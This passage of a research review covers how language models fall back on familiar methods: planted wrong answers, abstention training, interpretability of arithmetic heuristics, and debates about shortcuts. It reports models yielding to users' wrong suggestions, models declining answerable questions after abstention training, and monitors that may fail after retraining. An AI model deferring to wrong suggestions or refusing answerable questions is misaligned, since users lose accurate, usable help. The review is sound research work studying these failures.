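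### What the conversation already contains

A template can also come from the conversation. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested how models perform when the conversation already contains a wrong answer, either suggested by the user or apparently given earlier by the model. Three leading models of the time, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 43 questions about shapes. Their accuracy fell by an average of 39% after a wrong suggestion from the user and 37% after wrong answers that appeared to be their own.

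Repeating a mistake more often lowered accuracy further. Across three small open-weight models, one earlier mistake lowered accuracy by 10–42%, and five lowered it by 24–62%. On a set of difficult science questions with four options, the researchers chose the planted mistake at random from the three wrong options. A model unaffected by the planted mistake would choose that option in about a third of its wrong answers. After ten repetitions, each of the seven small models tested chose it in at least 75% of its wrong answers. How well a model had done on a question beforehand hardly predicted whether it would avoid the planted mistake.

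This resembles Luchins's water jar experiments, where a few rounds of practice were enough to make people stick to one method. But a person who joined a conversation after the user had accepted five identical answers without objecting might also conclude that the answer was acceptable. An experiment in which the user says each time that the answer is wrong would help separate these explanations.

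A correct example can also narrow a model's choices. In one programming task, Claude initially counted how many letters in a short word were out of place. After seeing a valid solution that listed the answer for every possible order of the letters, it copied that solution exactly. The reduction was sound, but the list would be useless for longer words.

Examples can lead a model to abandon a method it knows. *FindStatBench* (2026) asked a Qwen3 model to write programs for mathematical objects such as partitions (ways of writing a whole number as a sum). On tasks that turn one object into another, accuracy fell from 70.8% with no examples to 43.5% with five. Three well-known operations accounted for the whole loss. The model seems to have tried to infer a rule from the examples instead of using the standard definition, and its programs did not fit the examples. But on tasks that calculate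 a number from an object, accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.2%.

### How far away the answer is

An older experiment suggests that models rely more on surface cues at the start of a long solution. In *First Heuristic Then Rational*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) gave four models, including GPT-4, problems like this one: Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. How many does Judy have? The shortest solution goes from Peggy (5) to Walter (7) to Judy (9). The fact about Judy's mother is irrelevant, but it shares the name "Judy" with the question.

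In an initial test, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 were more likely to use an irrelevant fact added to a school word problem when the fact shared a name with the question. GPT-4 used a random irrelevant fact in 21% of problems and one that shared a name with the question in 36%. For PaLM 2, the figures were 18% and 58%.

Aoki and colleagues tested models on problems with five steps. Before each step, they gave the model the correct solution so far and recorded whether it chose the right fact next or a tempting but irrelevant one. The models chose the irrelevant fact more often when more steps remained, and the trend was clearest for PaLM 2 and GPT-4. They conclude that models can look only a limited number of steps ahead and fall back on surface cues when the answer is further away.

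Another possible explanation is that the earlier correct steps showed the model which facts to follow. Every problem had five steps, so a model with fewer steps left had always seen more correct ones. Comparing the third step of a four-step problem with the third step of an eight-step problem would keep the number of earlier correct steps the same and change only the number of steps left.

A poor initial choice of approach matters more if models seldom revise it. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models changed approach in only about 6% of solutions. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, solutions with such a change were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the others. Models are more likely to change approach when a problem is already going badly, so this difference does not mean that changing is harmful.

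### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

If rewards for final answers are part of the problem, one remedy is to reward correct reasoning too. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, tried this with chess, where a strong program can check almost every claim. They first taught models to write their analysis in a fixed format, listing candidate moves, what each captures and how likely it is to win. During reinforcement learning, software checked each claim and added reward for the correct ones.

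| Training of Qwen3-8B | Best move found | Chosen move matches the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 21% | 96% |
| Then reward for the move alone | 53% | 72% |
| Then reward for the move and the claims | 54% | 98% |

For a second model, rewarding only the move reduced the agreement between its moves and its own analysis (last column) from 98% to 31%. A much smaller model showed a similar pattern in school mathematics. Its final accuracy was 76% whether the reward covered only the answer or the steps as well, but rewarding the steps raised the share of correct arithmetic steps from 66% to 91%.

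Kim and colleagues did not test altered problems, and better reasoning steps would not necessarily stop a model from substituting a familiar problem for the one it was given. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1/12 to the altered round-table problem, its calculation 10/120 = 1/12 was correct. A program that checked only the arithmetic would have rewarded it. The program would also have to check the claim that every order of the three presenters counts as a success.

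### Practice with problems that have no answer

Another remedy is to include problems on which the usual method fails. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for saying "I don't know" to those. The effect of this reward is easy to calculate. Let *q* be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and *p* its chance of solving the problem if there is an answer. Attempting the problem earns (1 − *q*)*p* on average, and declining earns *q*, so declining pays when

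*q* > *p*/(1 + *p*)

For *p* = 0.7, this applies to any problem that is at least 41% likely to be unanswerable. In ordinary training every problem is answerable (*q* = 0), so declining is never the better choice.

The change was large for three of the four models. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 81% of unanswerable word problems, up from 1%. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell from 90% to 88% on GSM8K and from 55% to 47% on a small set of competition problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed.

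The training problems were all mathematical, but after training, Qwen2.5-7B also declined 94% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 1%. This doesn't establish that the model learned to recognize unanswerable questions in a new subject, because the factual test contained no answerable questions, and a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%.

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of question and found that models often noticed missing information but answered anyway. One DeepSeek model noted missing information in 45% of unanswerable questions but declined to answer only 19%. Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, trains a model to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it is not. The model loses a point for declining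 an answerable question, which raises the threshold for *p* = 0.7 from 41% to 63%.

The training material was mainly mathematical, while the tests also covered history, science and medical diagnosis. The last column is calculated from the published figures and measures the same kind of difference as the selectivity score for the car-wash questions.

| Model | Method | Declined when unanswerable | Declined when answerable | Difference |
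|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | None | 18.6% | 0% | 19 points |
| | Prompt to check for missing information | 52.7% | 0.4% | 52 points |
| | Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same material | 52.7% | 0.6% | 52 points |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 7.6% | 81 points |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 21.1% | 0% | 21 points |
| | Prompt to check for missing information | 65.8% | 1.2% | 65 points |
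| | Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same material | 63.6% | 1.0% | 63 points |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 5.3% | 67 points |

The DeepSeek model became far more selective. For Qwen3-30B, a prompt alone could produce most of the gain, and training added only 2 or 3 points. Prompting worked better here than it did for Li and colleagues with everyday scenarios, perhaps because "check whether anything is missing" describes the exact fault in the test. Judge-Then-Solve also lowered the models' accuracy on answerable questions, from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen.

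When a problem is missing a fact, asking for it or answering with a formula can be more useful than declining to answer. Tong and colleagues gave the highest reward for asking the user for the missing fact, a smaller one for an answer that leaves it as a variable, and an even smaller one for declining. Inventing a value without saying so earned −1. This training raised Qwen3-8B's score on their test to 51.7, compared with 48.7 after training that rewarded only "I don't know". The models learned early in training to decline, but took longer to learn to ask or give a formula. Training on a larger share of incomplete problems improved this behaviour further but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones.

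### Whether the training carries over

A model that has learned to look for missing information might still miss the changed order of the presenters, because the round-table problem includes everything needed to solve it. It is therefore crucial to test whether practice with one kind of failure helps with another.

*AgentRobustBench* (2026) tested whether models that use software tools handle a new kind of disturbance better after training on other kinds. One small model trained on examples with two kinds of disturbance had 23.0% accuracy on a third kind, compared with 18.8% for a model trained on undisturbed examples. When the training also included the third kind, with the same number of examples, accuracy reached 30.3%, making the improvement over undisturbed training nearly three times as large.

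Nam and colleagues had similar success when they trained small models on questions with planted wrong answers and rewarded them for answering correctly anyway. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy by 43% after earlier mistakes by the model and by 60% after wrong suggestions from the user, averaged over familiar and new sets of questions. Qwen3-4B improved greatly on questions about people's motives but did slightly worse than the ordinarily trained model on a broad test of academic subjects. The main comparison also includes only wrong suggestions, so a model could do well by learning to avoid whatever the user proposes. Including some correct suggestions would reveal that habit.

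Two other methods target the shortcut itself. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for training examples that encourage shortcuts by examining how each example would change the model's parameters. They then adjust the training to favour reasoning that generalises. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and use another model to rewrite each question with the misleading feature changed. The system then takes a weighted average of the answers. The results came close to those of retraining on balanced data, but the method requires someone to know which feature is misleading. With a hard alteration, that feature may also be the fact that decides the answer.

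## What happens inside the model

Interpretability researchers often can't tell from a model's answers whether it checked its method, so they look inside the model. They measure its internal activity on a prompt, change part of that activity, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that part helped produce the answer.

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. The network keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads copy information from one token to another, while neurons respond to patterns in the information already at a token. After the last layer, the network uses the list at the final token to score every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

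### Subtraction with many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four models did simple arithmetic. The models are now old, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. The main example was 226 − 68 = 158 in Llama3-8B, which encodes any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

To find the components involved, the researchers ran the model on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, recorded one component's activity, and inserted it into the run on 226 − 68. The component mattered if this made 158 less probable or the other problem's answer more probable. Only a few attention heads mattered, and they copied the numbers and the operation sign to the final token. Neurons in the upper half of the network then produced the answer at that token. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most correct answers.

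Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to a feature of one number, such as whether it was even, and often supplied that information to later layers.

No single rule of this kind gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose, with invented rules, that a model has to choose among the numbers from 0 to 999:

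- The result is between 150 and 180 (31 numbers).
- The result ends in 8 (100 numbers).
- The result leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7 (143 numbers).

Only 158 fits all three. Another 20 numbers fit two, 231 fit one and 748 fit none. If each rule makes the numbers that fit it 100 times as likely relative to the rest, the probability of 158 is

100³ ÷ (100³ + 20 × 100² + 231 × 100 + 748) ≈ 0.82

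The first rule alone would give 158 a probability of about 2.5%. A real model has many more rules, and they are weaker, but they add up in the same way.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the rule by an average of 29 points from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. It fell much further when they removed neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with published snapshots from its training, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined. The rules had developed gradually and did not replace an earlier method.

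The researchers also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. A model that works this way can therefore fail on one subtraction and succeed on a similar one without misunderstanding subtraction in general.

Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorisation and a true algorithm. Their categories cover only rules that people can recognise, and they could not classify 9% of the important neurons. A model that reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently, because the column method taught in schools depends on separate digits.

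### Two routes to 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mixture of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Because one neuron often takes part in several unrelated tasks, they trained a second network to approximate the model with 30 million "features", which are usually easier to interpret. They traced how the features affected one another and then tested the result by changing features in the original model. (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons are easier to describe than many researchers had assumed, so this substitute network may turn out to be less necessary.)

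To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once:

1. One route estimated the size of the sum. It treated the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and arrived at a sum near 92.
2. The other found the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

Of the numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95, which is the answer.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method schools teach, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the same internal features were active as before, with the rough estimate taking the place of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and to add through a separate process. Claude gave this explanation after a one-word answer. If it had written out the column addition first,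 the written digits could have affected the result, though a chain of thought can be unreliable too.

### How a problem reaches the right method

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit sum. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the year of volume 36 is

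1959 + 36 = 1995

When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so the original feature helped produce the date. Treating the citation as a sum works as long as the journal publishes exactly one volume a year. If the journal had skipped a year, the same addition would give the wrong date.

The experiment shows that the model used addition, but not whether anything in the model represented that condition. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model must first work out that addition is appropriate and which numbers to add. This step is the most important one for the study of substitution, but they leave how the model does it to future work.

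When the model is given (4 + 5) × 3, its features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9. Other features, which represent the type of expression, lead it to use 9 as an intermediate result and answer 27. This suggests that the type of problem the model recognises helps determine what it does with a calculation.

A diagnosis the model has recognised can steer its answer in a similar way. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right of her abdomen and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked Claude which other symptom to ask about. Claude suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features representing pre-eclampsia were active even though the prompt never named it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite,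 which fits the other diagnosis its features represented, a gallbladder problem.

This is good evidence that the model's answer depended on a diagnosis it had not written down, but not that the model weighed the symptoms properly. In a different case, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, Claude suggested asking about chest pain, and the researchers could not tell whether it had compared how likely the possible diagnoses were. Running the same analysis on matched pairs of patients would be more informative, because the decisive detail should then strengthen one diagnosis and weaken the other.

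*The Riddle Riddle* suggests that the format of a riddle is enough to make models look for a trick, but the evidence comes only from the models' answers. If a model has features that represent "this is a riddle", suppressing them should raise its accuracy on altered riddles.

A shortcut and a longer chain of reasoning can both contribute to the same answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku used features for Texas to arrive at Austin, and replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. But the model also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The question of whether a model reasoned or took a shortcut may therefore have no single answer, even for one short sentence.

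Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because their method worked on them. The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model did.

### Recall and reasoning

If a model used different internal modes for remembering and reasoning, researchers might be able to detect when it relied on a remembered solution. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a difference in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

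They recorded the list of numbers at the end of each question, just before the model began its answer. They then averaged the lists for questions that need reasoning, such as school word problems, and subtracted the average for questions that need recall, such as the capital of a country:

**r** = (average for reasoning questions) − (average for recall questions)

The result, **r**, is a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in one large test needed, and these ratings correlated strongly with the questions' positions along **r** in both models compared (0.84 and 0.75).

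To find out whether the direction affected answers, the researchers added a multiple of **r** to the model's activity **h** while it worked:

**h**′ = **h** + α**r**

The researchers tuned the size of α on separate questions, then used a positive α on reasoning questions and a negative one on recall questions. The table shows accuracy before and after this intervention. MMLU-Pro is a test covering many academic subjects, which they divided using GPT-4o's ratings, and PopQA consists of factual questions.

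| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K (reasoning) | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% | 41.1% → 48.3% | 33.4% → 35.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% | 37.5% → 50.1% | 29.2% → 30.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 43.6% | 30.1% → 30.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% | 19.4% → 25.0% | 19.2% → 20.1% |

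Across all six sets of questions, the average gain was 3.9 points for both reasoning and recall. The direction clearly affects answers, but the effect is usually small outside MMLU-Pro. The researchers also chose which way to push on each set of questions, and a model working alone would have to make that choice itself.

One of their examples shows why reasoning is not the same as checking. A sound wave of frequency *f* travels through air at speed *v*, and the question asks for the speed of a wave of frequency 4*f*. Llama3-8B noted that the wavelength would be a quarter as long and answered *v*/4. It had forgotten to multiply by the higher frequency, which cancels the change:

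4*f* × (wavelength ÷ 4) = *v*

When the researchers pushed the model towards recall, it stated that the speed of sound in air does not depend on frequency and got the right answer. Recalling a fact was more reliable here than calculating. But a model can also reason at length with a method that does not fit the problem, so a strong "reasoning" signal would not rule out a substitution.

Hong and colleagues also pushed the models towards recall on GSM-Symbolic, which contains new versions of GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell more than it did on the originals, which they take as a sign that the models had memorised some of the originals. But the new versions contain larger numbers, so accuracy may have fallen more because the push made the models worse at arithmetic.

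It is also unclear what the direction represents. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) repeated the comparison with 400 questions and Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. A single direction sorted 99.75% of the questions correctly into mathematics problems and factual questions. But a simple program that checked only which words each question contained sorted 96% correctly, so the direction may largely reflect subject matter. Hong and colleagues found some evidence against this in their own models, where one direction separated the two kinds of question across several subjects and in both English and Chinese.

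Nabi also compared the small model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning. A single direction still separated the questions, but it was about 63 degrees away from the original on average. A monitor built around the original direction might therefore stop working properly after more training.

Another way of separating memory from reasoning groups arithmetic with memory instead. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited models' parameters to remove memorised text. The edit also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts, while logical reasoning and answering from a supplied text survived. This fits the view that models do arithmetic with a large collection of narrow rules. A school word problem probably needs both reasoning, to work out which calculation to do, and arithmetic, to do it.

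### Evidence for abstract rules

Other experiments have found mechanisms that look much more like general rules. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama3-70B could continue ABA and ABB patterns from examples. For instance, after "lamp, fork, lamp", "river, coin, river" and "desk, shoe", the next word should be "desk", because the pattern is ABA. If the examples followed ABB, it would be "shoe". The actual test used random tokens, so word associations could not give the answer, and the model was right 95% of the time.

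The researchers traced the answer through three groups of attention heads:

1. Heads in the early layers compare the words in each example and mark the last one as an A or a B, according to which earlier word it repeats.
2. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
3. Heads in the later layers find the word that plays that part in the unfinished example, here "desk".

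To test the first two steps, the researchers took two prompts in which the same word was an A in one and a B in the other, and copied the activity of these heads from one prompt to the other. This made the model more likely to give the answer that fit the other pattern. When they switched off the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all of the less relevant heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

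This is strong evidence against the view that models only retrieve text resembling what they have seen. However, the first two groups of heads also carried some information about the particular words, so the mechanism is not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why a problem's content can affect models' reasoning even when it should make no difference.

Whether a model learns such a rule depends on its training examples. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of puzzle. They then replaced the internal mark for A with the mark for B, or the reverse, and measured how often the answer changed to the one the other pattern would give. They call this the flip rate.

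| Training | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 different examples | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 100 tokens, 2 patterns | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100 tokens, 10 patterns | 95% |
| Every token can be an A or a B | 98% |
| Every token is always an A or always a B | near 0% |

In the last row, a network can learn which tokens are As and which are Bs without learning the pattern. Its accuracy on ordinary test problems was still close to perfect, so only the internal test revealed a difference. When Li and Webb reversed the roles of the tokens, networks with a small vocabulary failed, as expected if they relied on a shortcut. But networks with larger vocabularies passed at every level of bias, so a low flip rate may not always mean a network will fail.

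Some networks trained on small vocabularies reached high accuracy while their flip rate was still low, and the flip rate rose sharply only after much more training. Varied examples seem to help because they make the shortcut less useful, which is a reason to train on problems where the usual method fails. But these are tiny networks on an artificial task, and nobody has shown that the flip rate works as well for everyday questions in large models.

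A large set of training examples can still lack variety. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model on solutions to a million random 15-puzzles, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements, and the model solved 99.9% of new random ones. But it failed on a puzzle that was one move from completion, and gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%. Only about one random puzzle in three million is within 20 moves of completion, so a million examples would probably include none. Bhatia's results come from the model's moves, not its internal activity, so they don't show whether it used a collection of small rules.

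### Looking for a check inside the model

The arithmetic experiments show that a collection of small rules can generalise well, so finding heuristics inside a model does not mean that it substituted a familiar problem for the one it was given. Researchers would need to find out whether the model represented the condition its method relies on, and whether that condition affected the answer.

*The Validation Gap* (2025) examined how models check arithmetic. The models always calculated sums such as 5 + 8 correctly, but they had trouble noticing when a prompt contained a wrong result. Different components did the calculating and the checking, and the checking components worked in the middle layers, before the calculated result was fully available. When the researchers made that result available to the checking components, the models detected far more of the errors in which the prompt gave the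 same wrong result in two places.

A model can therefore have the information it needs for a check without using it. This may also happen when a model recommends walking to a car wash. But checking a calculation is easier than checking a method. In the altered round-table problem, the calculation 10/120 = 1/12 was correct, so it would have passed a check of the arithmetic.

Newer tools could help with larger models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way to read out the concepts represented in a model's middle layers. In their tests, it revealed intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than earlier versions, though they present the result as preliminary. Such tools matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude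 models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The same update says that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to explain models completely to safety work with nearer-term uses. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A full account of how a large model chooses its methods is therefore unlikely soon, but a test for one particular condition would require a much less complete explanation.

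None of these methods can yet prove that a model checked a condition. Finding "the car has to be there" in a model's activity would show that the model represented the requirement, but the requirement might still not have affected its answer, just as GPT-5 mentioned some decisive medical details and then explained them away. A stronger test would remove that representation when someone wants to wash the car and insert it when someone only wants a gift card. If the recommendation changed both times and unrelated answers stayed the same, the condition was probably controlling the choice. Researchers would have to repeat this with many conditions and wordings before relying on it for untested questions.

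## Efficient generalisation or harmful shortcut: the arguments

Knowing exactly how a model chooses its method would not settle whether it should check that method more often. Defenders of the shortcut can argue that most problems that look familiar are familiar, and that checking takes time and computation. They can add that people, including experts, work the same way, and that models now do well on trick questions they used to get wrong. Critics can answer that the errors are stated confidently and are hard to notice, and that standard test scores don't reveal them. They can also argue that people often need help most with the rare exceptions, and that everyone who uses the same model is exposed to the same mistakes.

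### When a check is worth its cost

The case for efficiency borrows from a theory of human thinking. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, explain people's mental habits as good uses of limited time, memory and attention. On their account, the best heuristic, or rule of thumb, is the one that maximises

E[value of the result] − E[cost of reaching it]

where E means the average over what might happen. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles may take the second without looking at the other five, because it always pays at least $5.50. People needn't calculate any of this, since evolution and learning have usually found a good rule for them already. Training might do the same for a model.

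The formula also shows when a check is worthwhile. Suppose that a share *q* of familiar-looking problems are not what they seem, that a wrong answer costs *L*, and that a check costs *c* and always leads to the right answer. Skipping the check loses *qL* on average, so it pays only while

*qL* < *c*, or *L* < *c*/*q*

With invented values of 2% for *q* and 0.2 units for *c*, the limit is 0.2/0.02 = 10 units. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) calls the difference *qL* − *c* the value of computation, meaning the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberating.

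| | Cost of a wrong answer | Average loss without a check | Cost of a check | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual question | 1 unit | 0.02 units | 0.2 units | Skip the check |
| Diagnosis | 1,000 units | 20 units | 0.2 units | Check |

For the diagnosis, checking would pay even if only one familiar-looking case in 1,000 were misleading.

Real checks are less reliable. Suppose that the check catches 80% of the misleading problems but also rejects the usual method in 5% of the ordinary ones, at a cost of 1 unit each time. It then pays only when

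0.02 × 0.8 × *L* > 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 1

which means that *L* must be above about 15.6 units instead of 10.

If most familiar-looking problems are familiar, then *q* is small, but nobody knows how small it is for the questions people actually ask. Lieder and Griffiths allow for such ignorance by defining the best heuristic relative to what a person has been able to learn about the world. Similarly, a model's habits could suit its training text, where altered riddles are rare, but not the questions its users ask.

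Lieder and Griffiths do not offer their theory as a standard for judging people, and they think it is too early to know how well people meet it. In some simple visual tasks they review, people gathered too much evidence before deciding. So the theory can show that a shortcut might be the best use of limited resources, but finding out whether it is requires measuring the resources involved.

### Whether models save any effort

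The computation needed for checking is a better reason to omit a check from a quick answer than from a long one. On the car-wash question, one sentence would be enough to check that the car has to be there. On the altered birthday paradox, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 used more computation and gave worse answers. The developer pays for the extra computation, at least at first, while the user suffers most of the harm from a mistake, so a developer that considers only its own expenses will want too little checking.

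Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, offer better evidence that models adjust their effort. They gave four models puzzles with 3 to 16 variables, each either on or off. A known rule combines two of the variables to produce a result, and the model has to use a series of trials to work out which two. It can test one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials and cross off the pairs that each one rules out. There are 3 possible pairs with 3 variables and 120 with 16. The models tended to test pairs one at a time when there were few and to cross them off when there were many, although their training included no explicit reward for saving computation.

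They did this less when the rule was "exactly one of the two is on", and the Qwen models hardly did it at all. Hu and colleagues suggest that trials under this rule eliminate few pairs, so crossing off is not worth the effort. A simple calculation casts doubt on that. Suppose that 8 of 16 variables are on and every pair is equally likely:

- If the rule is "both are on", a positive result leaves 28 of the 120 pairs, but the more common negative result leaves 92. The average is about 77.
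- If the rule is "exactly one is on", a positive result leaves 64 and a negative one leaves 56. The average is about 60.

The second rule therefore eliminates more pairs on average. The models may have avoided crossing off for another reason, such as its being harder to do correctly. In any case, both strategies are valid on these puzzles, so the experiment cannot show whether a model would detect that a familiar method had stopped working.

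Aenugu considers when a solver should stop using familiar ideas and look for a new way to represent the problem. This is worthwhile when

E[cost of finding the new representation + cost of solving the problem with it] < E[cost of carrying on]

For example, a solver who would need 80 units of effort with the current representation should switch if finding the new one takes 30 and using it takes 20. Solvers don't know in advance how much effort these steps will take, so Aenugu proposes that they watch how much progress they make per unit of effort. A long decline suggests they need a new idea. John Napier complained about tedious long multiplications and invented logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

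This is sensible advice for someone who is stuck, but a solver who substitutes a familiar problem often isn't stuck. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 1/12 on the altered round-table problem without difficulty, so slow progress would not have prompted it to reconsider. Aenugu also argues that language models lack human limits on memory and patience and can use computation indiscriminately, which makes it harder to see their shortcuts as a way of saving effort.

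### Shortcuts that beat longer methods

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist and longtime defender of heuristics, argues that a shortcut can be more accurate than a longer method even when there is no need to save time or effort. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. If only one city has a team, the person chooses that city and ignores everything else. Otherwise, they move on to the next clue.

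Across 20 data sets, this rule predicted better than multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together. It used an average of 2.4 clues, compared with 7.7 for regression. Regression fitted the data it had seen more closely, but it also fitted some chance variation that did not recur in new data.

Gigerenzer and Brighton stress that such results depend on the environment. Counting clues without weighting them, for example, works well when the outcome is hard to predict, there are few examples to learn from and the clues overlap. The altered surgeon riddle doesn't meet these conditions, because its text gives the answer. Take-the-best starts with the most informative clue and ignores weaker ones, whereas a model that answers "the mother" follows weaker clues and ignores the most informative one. Diagnosis is more uncertain, but the models in *MedEinst* often gave too little weight to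 the one detail that was meant to distinguish the two diseases.

Even a good heuristic applies only under certain conditions. A baseball player can catch a ball without calculating where it will land, by watching it and adjusting their running speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. But this simple version of the heuristic works only once the ball is high in the air, so the player also has to know when to start using it.

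In an interview on El Podcast, Gigerenzer was sceptical of language models, which he thinks rely on correlations instead of understanding. He argued that AI works in stable settings such as chess. His defence of human heuristics therefore does not automatically apply to the heuristics of language models.

Gigerenzer and Brighton also cite Pólya's view that heuristics are indispensable for finding a proof and that analysis is needed to check it. The case that heuristic shortcuts are efficient is strongest when finding and checking are separate steps, as with the 2026 proofs that Lean checked, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no such checker.

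### What rising scores show

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's earlier criticisms of AI reasoning were wrong. He attributed the results to a training quirk in obsolete models and said models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. Scores on trick questions have also risen, and the best models have passed the human average on SimpleBench.

These improvements matter because fewer errors mean less harm. However, Bubeck was responding to a different criticism, that reasoning models' accuracy collapses on certain puzzles. A model can also do better on trick questions by treating every question as a trick, and Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on the active versions in CORE-100 came with some over-activation.

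Removing all of a model's shortcuts is not realistic. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) warns that removing even a few heuristics badly damages a model's reasoning, which supports the defenders' claim that models need them. The same report predicts that models will probably never have enough specific rules to eliminate serious errors, so correcting mistakes one at a time won't be enough. This supports the critics' claim that heuristics alone are insufficient.

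### Jagged intelligence

Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) makes the best-known argument that test scores hide such failures. "Jagged intelligence" describes AI that does extremely well on some problems and fails on others that seem similar. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the term to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024 and identifies a 2023 paper about AI's "jagged technological frontier" as a likely inspiration.

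Mitchell argues that in people, one skill often predicts similar skills, so an exam can indicate abilities it doesn't directly test. That inference is unsafe for a model, which may have seen the questions before or found a pattern that only works on the test. One neural network classified skin lesions accurately but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to rulers. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes a system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams and could still answer them after researchers removed the diagrams.

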